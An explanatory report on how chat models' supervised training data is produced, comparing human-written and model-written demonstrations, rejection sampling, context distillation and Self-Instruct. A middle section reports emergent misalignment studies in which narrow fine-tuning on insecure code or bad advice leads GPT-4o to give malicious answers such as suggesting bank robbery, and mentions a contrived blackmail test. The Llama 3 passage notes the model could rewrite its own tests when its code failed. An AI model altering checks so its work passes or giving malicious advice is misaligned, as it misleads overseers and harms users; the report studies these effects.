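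Losing variety can help users, as when a base model gives five different answers to a sum and a trained model gives only the correct one. The researchers therefore measured variety again among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did.

The loss of variety was especially large on prompts about contested opinions, where the final Think model had 78% less variety than the base model. In story writing, both supervised lines lost about 63%, although a judge model rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Individual stories may therefore be better, but someone who asks for sixteen ideas may get variations on two or three.

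These results suggest that having many people write the demonstrations could help preserve variety in the supervised stage, though neither study directly compared many human writers with a few. Kirk and colleagues' result also suggests that preference training could later remove much of that variety.

### Faulty demonstrations with wider effects

Wrong solutions in mathematics did little lasting harm when later training rewarded correct answers, but some faulty examples can affect behaviour far outside their own subject. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

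Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and extended the finding to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In datasets of 6,000 good and bad examples, mild misbehaviour appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad.

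The researchers explain this through characters that the base model learned from its training text. They found a component of GPT-4o's internal activity that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable people. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Making such a character more likely would lower the training loss by making bad car advice more probable, but it would also make bad answers to other questions more probable.

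The bad advice in these examples was deliberately generated with models rather than written by annotators, so the experiments don't show what ordinary human mistakes would do. Wang and colleagues tested this with human-written material, including insecure functions from public software, poor mathematics answers, and questions and answers with missing context. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned. Faulty human data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than good human data, and it hardly activated the component linked to questionable characters.

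That is reassuring about ordinary errors, but the researchers don't rule out the effect for more clearly malicious human writing. Training on human-written answers could also make GPT-4o incoherent within 5 to 10 training steps, even when the data was harmless. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the answers reduced this problem, possibly because the rewritten text was closer to its own output.

Good examples appeared to reverse the misbehaviour quickly. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code left only 0.1% of its answers misaligned. Retraining it on a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often, so good examples from another subject may suppress the wider misbehaviour without removing the original fault.

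Later studies disagree about how little good data is enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in answer length between the datasets. When the researchers matched the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and recovery. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers took three open models trained on 12 kinds of bad data and retrained them on 12 kinds of good data. Broad misbehaviour was low after most combinations. Good data usually helps, but the figure of 120 examples is not a reliable estimate of how much a developer needs.

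The effect is also less common than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave more widely, so stopping training early avoided this in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

Wang and colleagues added the bad examples to a finished chat model and repaired it with more supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't show whether preference training would remove broad misbehaviour that started with the demonstrations.

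Deleting suspect demonstrations may not keep unwanted habits out of a model. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a Google DeepMind team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. The new model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when a Gemini model had written the answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's original answers, which other models had written.

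The researchers then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern with 540 role-playing prompts and a contrived test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. Apparently the remaining Gemini answers were enough to bring the habits back, while the replacements gave the model a different way to respond. If human-written demonstrations work the same way, a developer that finds a bad set should have the answers rewritten instead of deleting them.

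## Where model-written answers have replaced human ones

Meta stopped commissioning demonstrations for Llama 2-Chat once it had 27,540 of them. To check their quality, Touvron and colleagues at Meta read 180 examples and compared the annotators' answers with answers sampled from the model trained on the demonstrations. They were surprised to find the model's answers often competitive, and concluded that annotators could spend more of their time on preference comparisons. Meta went on to collect over 1.4 million comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

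The check is weak evidence on its own. Touvron and colleagues give no win rate, and 180 examples are too few to measure one precisely. If the model's answers were better half the time, the win rate in a sample of that size could easily fall anywhere from 43% to 57%. A model can also match a typical annotator and still write much worse answers than the best one.

Meta's decision was reasonable even if the model wrote no better than people. If a model writes about as well as the annotators at a tiny fraction of the price, and annotators can recognise its better answers, paying them to choose will produce more good answers than paying them to write.

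### Keeping the best of many samples

Rejection sampling turns those choices into new demonstrations. A developer samples $K$ answers to a prompt, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on the kept answers with the ordinary supervised loss. If the scores rank answers correctly, the chance that the kept answer is among the best tenth of what the model would write is

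$$1 - 0.9^K$$

If each sampled answer independently has a 10% chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one good answer is 65% with 10 samples and 96% with 30. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then makes the model's typical answer more like its best ones, and the developer can repeat the process with the improved model. The method can't select an answer that the model never writes. If the reward model is biased towards long answers, the new demonstrations will also be long.

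Meta used rejection sampling for the first four rounds of Llama 2-Chat's preference training and added PPO after that. Only the largest model generated the answers, and the smaller models trained on the selected ones. The third version trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhyming lines, a skill that at least one annotator had demonstrated with the poem about the chemical elements. Meta corrected this by also including the best answers from all the earlier versions.

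For Llama 3, released in 2024, rejection sampling supplied much of the supervised training data:

1. Annotators held conversations with the models. At each turn they compared two answers from different models and rated how much better one was. They sometimes improved the better answer, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change.
2. Meta trained a reward model on these rankings. An edited answer ranked above the original, which ranked above the rejected one.
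3. For each prompt the annotators had written, the best available chat model produced new answers, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta filtered the selected answers for quality and removed near-duplicates.
5. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers, together with other model-written examples and a small amount of human-curated data. It then applied DPO, the method that trains directly on comparisons.
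6. The resulting models took part in the next round of conversations. Meta went through six rounds.

In the early rounds, model-written answers contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. A model's mannerisms can spread through more of the data than one careless annotator's, because they can appear in every answer the model writes.

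### What people still wrote for Llama 3

The division of work between people and models depended on the task.

| Kind of answer | Main source of the answers | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | Llama 3, with a reward model choosing among samples | Wrote prompts, compared answers and edited some |
| Code | Llama 3 and a version specialised in code | Annotated examples with the specialised version |
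| Mathematics | Llama 3, filtered against known answers | Wrote prompts for skills the model was weak at |
| Long documents | Earlier versions of Llama 3 | Very little, since reading the documents took too long |
| Using tools such as web search | Llama 3 | Chose between messages or edited them one at a time |
| Other languages | Existing datasets, translations and Llama 3 | Linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4% of the data |

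For tool use, Meta first fine-tuned the model on model-written examples so that annotators would have less to correct. The annotators then worked through tasks with the model, one message at a time. If both messages the model proposed had serious problems, the annotator edited one, and the conversation continued from the edited version. This gave the model examples of good messages in situations its own earlier actions had led to, much like the interactive training Ross and Bagnell proposed for imitation learning.

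The smaller Llama 3 models improved when they trained on code answers from a larger one, but training the largest model on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta therefore added information that the model didn't already have, by running each program and returning any error messages to the model for another attempt. It kept only the conversations that ended with code that passed its tests. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Llama 3 also wrote the tests and could change them when its code failed, so passing them didn't guarantee a correct program.

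Models were better suited than annotators to writing admissions of ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers should avoid teaching a model to state facts it hasn't already learned, but an annotator can't tell which facts those are. Meta had Llama 3 write questions about passages from its pretraining data and answer each one several times without seeing the passage. When its answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the demonstration.

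### Starting from a long prompt

From the start, Anthropic avoided commissioning a large set of demonstrations. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), its researchers began with a prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the 4,600-word prompt without much planning. It was about a hundredth as long as InstructGPT's demonstrated answers combined.

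A base model that reads this prompt before a user's question tends to continue in the same manner. But the prompt takes up space in the model's limited context and makes every answer more expensive to compute. The researchers therefore trained a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they called context distillation. With $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for a passage of text and $p_0$ for the original model, training minimises

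$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

over passages from a large collection, such as the pretraining text. The original model reads the prompt followed by a passage and gives its next-token probabilities. The copy reads the passage alone and learns to give the same probabilities.

Context distillation differs from supervised fine-tuning on the 14 conversations. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next, and context distillation trains the copy to predict 64 without the prompt. Fine-tuning on the list instead teaches a model that such lists are common, so it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64. A model fine-tuned on only 14 conversations may also memorise them, whereas context distillation can use as many passages as the developer likes.

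On many tests, the copy did about as well as the original model with the prompt, though contractors who talked to both found the copy slightly worse. The prompt contained no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt made small models worse at some language and coding tasks but had little effect on large ones. The researchers also warned that a model might only imitate the honest tone of the conversations, for instance by implying that it could book a flight.

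In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic started all its RLHF models from models trained by context distillation. Annotators wrote messages to the 52-billion-parameter version and chose between its replies, producing the first 86,000 comparisons. This shows that RLHF can begin without thousands of commissioned answers, although people still wrote the short prompt that set the assistant's tone and behavior.

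In one test, a reward model trained only on model-written answers strongly preferred a subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections to a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The researchers had written both replies, and they suspected that the reward model misjudged the inaccurate one because it was unlike the model-written answers in the training data.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

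Self-Instruct, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a language model to write both the prompts and the answers. The researchers give the model a few examples from a small set of human-written tasks, and it generates new tasks and answers them. They then filter out unusable or repetitive examples, add the rest to the set and repeat the process.

Stanford's Alpaca project used a version of this method to generate 52,002 pairs of prompts and answers with GPT-3.5, then fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on them. Human writing served only as a seed for the dataset. Despite the larger dataset, the resulting model was no better than LIMA, which was trained on a thousand examples.

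Cost was an important reason for this change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, links researchers' growing interest in model-written training data to the expense of human annotation. Consistency was another reason. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) took 9,716 prompts from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers had also written answers, and paired them with new answers from GPT-3.5 to get a more uniform style and less dependence on earlier turns of the conversation. It left using the volunteers' answers to future work, so it doesn't show whether the replacements were better.

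### Human prompts with model-written answers

A developer can keep human-written prompts while replacing the answers. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether such prompts are still useful in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took about 454,000 opening messages from a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots and replaced the original replies with ones written by two newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

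They compared the result with Magpie, a group of datasets in which models wrote the prompts as well as the answers. The data came from a chat model given only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continued with a plausible request, which it then answered.

The table compares results for Llama 3.1 8B using the same number of examples and the same model to write the answers. GPT-4 graded the trained models' replies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations.

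| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Score with human prompts | Score with model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

These comparisons may overstate the advantage of human prompts. To match the sizes of the datasets, Ma and colleagues kept the examples from their own collection whose answers another model scored highest, which in the first row meant only about the best tenth. With the full datasets, human prompts led to higher scores for three of the four base models. OLMo 2 13B scored higher overall with Magpie (6.85 against 6.49) but lower on the first reply. Unlike Ma and colleagues' dataset, that Magpie dataset included follow-up turns.

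The quality of the answers mattered more than who wrote the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when trained on the chatbots' original replies from 2023, even though the researchers picked the best reply when a prompt had several. It scored 6.82 when trained on Llama 3.1 405B's answers to the same collection of human prompts. That gain of almost 2.7 points is about four times the advantage the table shows for human prompts.

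These experiments support collecting requests from real people, but they can't show whether people or models should write the answers, because none of the datasets had human-written ones.

### Why models learn well from other models' text

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human and model-written answers to the same questions. The human answers came with public datasets for mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the alternatives. The researchers fine-tuned two small chat models on each set, using 1,000 examples for mathematics and common sense and fewer for programming. These are the results for Mistral 7B, tested on new questions from the same dataset:

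| Task | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |

The differences were smaller for Llama 2 13B, and on one programming test the human answers led to a slightly better result than Claude's. Training on human answers also harmed related skills more. Mistral answered 41.3% of GSM8K questions correctly before any of this training. Its score fell to 26.4% after it trained on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3% when it trained on GPT-4's instead.

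Greater detail may partly explain GPT-4's advantage, but it can't be the whole reason. GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones, yet when it wrote still longer, step-by-step solutions, Mistral's algebra score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

Ren and colleagues proposed that a model learns better from answers familiar to it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Both small models had much lower perplexity on other models' answers than on human ones.

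To separate familiarity from content, the researchers had GPT-4 write an answer and then paraphrase it. They put the versions with low perplexity for Mistral in one training set and those with high perplexity in another. Training on the familiar versions gave 30.3% on algebra and 60.0% on GSM8K, compared with 23.1% and 54.7% for the unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that wording matters, though an unusual paraphrase may also be less clear.

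Human answers became more useful when Mistral rewrote them in its own style. Only 73.7% of its rewritten GSM8K solutions kept the correct answer, but Mistral scored 51.0% after training on those, compared with 43.4% after training on all the originals. Rewriting worked less well for algebra, where only 24% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A third approach kept most of a small model's own answer and had GPT-4 fix only the mistakes. Training Mistral on these corrected answers worked about as well as training it on GPT-4's own, even though the corrected answers were shorter.

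A model's familiarity with its own answers did not make up for bad reasoning in them. When Mistral trained only on its own correct answers to the common-sense questions, it scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when it trained on human answers. The questions were multiple choice, and in many of the answers that passed the filter for correctness, Mistral had reached the right option by bad reasoning.

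These results may not apply directly to commissioned demonstrations, for two reasons. The human answers were often terse solutions written for datasets, and paid experts following detailed instructions might write better ones. Both small models had also already been trained for chat, which may have made chatbot-like text more familiar to them.

The experiments also stopped before reinforcement learning. An advantage that comes from familiarity might shrink or reverse at that stage, as the early gains from short solutions did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Testing this would require applying the same reinforcement learning to models trained on human-written answers and models trained on model-written ones.

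### Copying style without accuracy

Training on model-written answers can make a model seem to have improved more than it has. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained weaker open models to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters were impressed, but tests of specific abilities showed that the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident style much better than its accuracy.

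Training a model on another model's answers can change more than its tone. Ren and colleagues raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 percentage points by training it on a thousand GPT-4 solutions. Imitating DeepSeek R1's solutions also made a smaller model better at mathematics.

These findings are compatible. Imitation can improve accuracy when the demonstrations cover the task and the base model can learn it, but on other subjects it improves only the style of the answers. The same could happen with demonstrations written by human experts, because a model can copy a doctor's tone without learning what the doctor knows. This risk matters most where people or other models judge the results, as GPT-4 did for Ma and colleagues.

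### What human writers can add

Model-written answers vary less than human ones. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had 12 models answer the prompts in Dolly, the collection written by Databricks employees. The models' answers averaged three times the length of the employees' answers and scored 79.6 for variety of wording, against 89.2 for the employees', on a scale where 100 means no overlap. The difference in variety of meaning was small.

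The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the employees' answers, on answers from one model, or on a mixture from several. They measured the perplexity of each new model's answers under the original Llama, which is higher when the original Llama predicts the text less well. Average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on several models' and 2.68 after training on the employees', compared with 1.30 for the original Llama's own answers. Using several models therefore preserved some of the range that training on one model removed, but the employees' answers moved the model much further from its usual output. Higher perplexity isn't always an improvement, since nonsense would raise it too.

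Two studies from 2026 found similar patterns outside training data. *A Penny for Your Prompts* compared human and model-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers covered more themes, with a median of four against one, but were more alike. About 30% of the human answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 11% of the models', so a developer that used a model to stand in for public opinion would have underestimated that demand. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 500 people rated replies to posts from people seeking support. They liked the models' replies, even though these tended to follow a template.

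Human writers can make different mistakes from one another, so that most of their answers to any question are right. If a teacher model always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, sampling it more often repeats the errors. Models can also pass on subtler habits. For example, GPT-3.5's neutral answers made other models more neutral. Using several teachers helps only where their mistakes differ, and chatbots trained on similar text may share many mistakes.

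Human writers are hardest to replace when no model can do the task yet, as with WebGPT's text browser. They may also be needed for less common languages, but this is harder to prove. Ma and colleagues translated their English prompts into Japanese and had models answer them. Models trained on these answers followed Japanese instructions well but lacked knowledge of Japanese history and social customs. The best teacher model in English also wasn't the best in Japanese: Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.64 after training on answers from Gemma 2 27B and 5.05 after training on answers from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Human-written Japanese answers might not have filled the gaps in knowledge, though, because fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly, and knowledge of Japanese culture improved mainly when a model had further pretraining on Japanese text.

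Meta mostly avoided machine translation for Llama 3 because translated text can sound unnatural and carry over cultural assumptions. It made an exception for mathematical reasoning, where the language is simple and the translations had few problems.

Legal terms are another reason to hire people to write answers. Ma and colleagues note that the licences of proprietary models restrict using those models' answers to develop other language models. A developer can avoid this restriction by commissioning its own answers or, as Ma and colleagues did, by using an open-weight model with a permissive licence. This argument for human writing is therefore weaker than it was when the best available teacher models were all proprietary.

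### How many answers people still write

Meta's account of Llama 3 gives only part of the human share. It sorts the supervised examples by subject, not by writer, and describes the human-curated part simply as small. The exception is the data in other languages:

| Source of the non-English data | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing language datasets, rewritten as conversations | 44.2% |
| Translated reasoning problems | 34.6% |
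| Rejection sampling | 18.8% |
| Linguists and native speakers | 2.4% |

People probably also wrote much of the text in the existing datasets, though not for Llama 3, so the full share of human writing is likely above 2.4%. The share of newly commissioned answers may be lower than 2.4%, because linguists and native speakers contributed mostly open-ended prompts. Non-English examples made up 3% of the main supervised data, so if both percentages count examples, the contributions from linguists and native speakers were less than a thousandth of the total.

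More recent open models also rely heavily on model-written answers. People wrote none of the reasoning answers that the Olmo 3 Think models first learned from. The earlier OLMo 2 used several datasets, including WildChat, in which members of the public wrote the prompts and GPT models wrote the replies. People refined model-drafted solutions to produce DeepSeek-R1's first demonstrations.

These examples don't show what companies that buy expert writing do. Dzieza's interviews show that professionals were still writing ideal answers for AI developers in 2026, but the number of people hired is weak evidence of how much of the training data they wrote. A company can train a model on an expert's answer, write a rubric from it, or keep it for testing. Data vendors often conceal which developer a project is for, so even the writers may not know whether a model was trained to imitate their answers.
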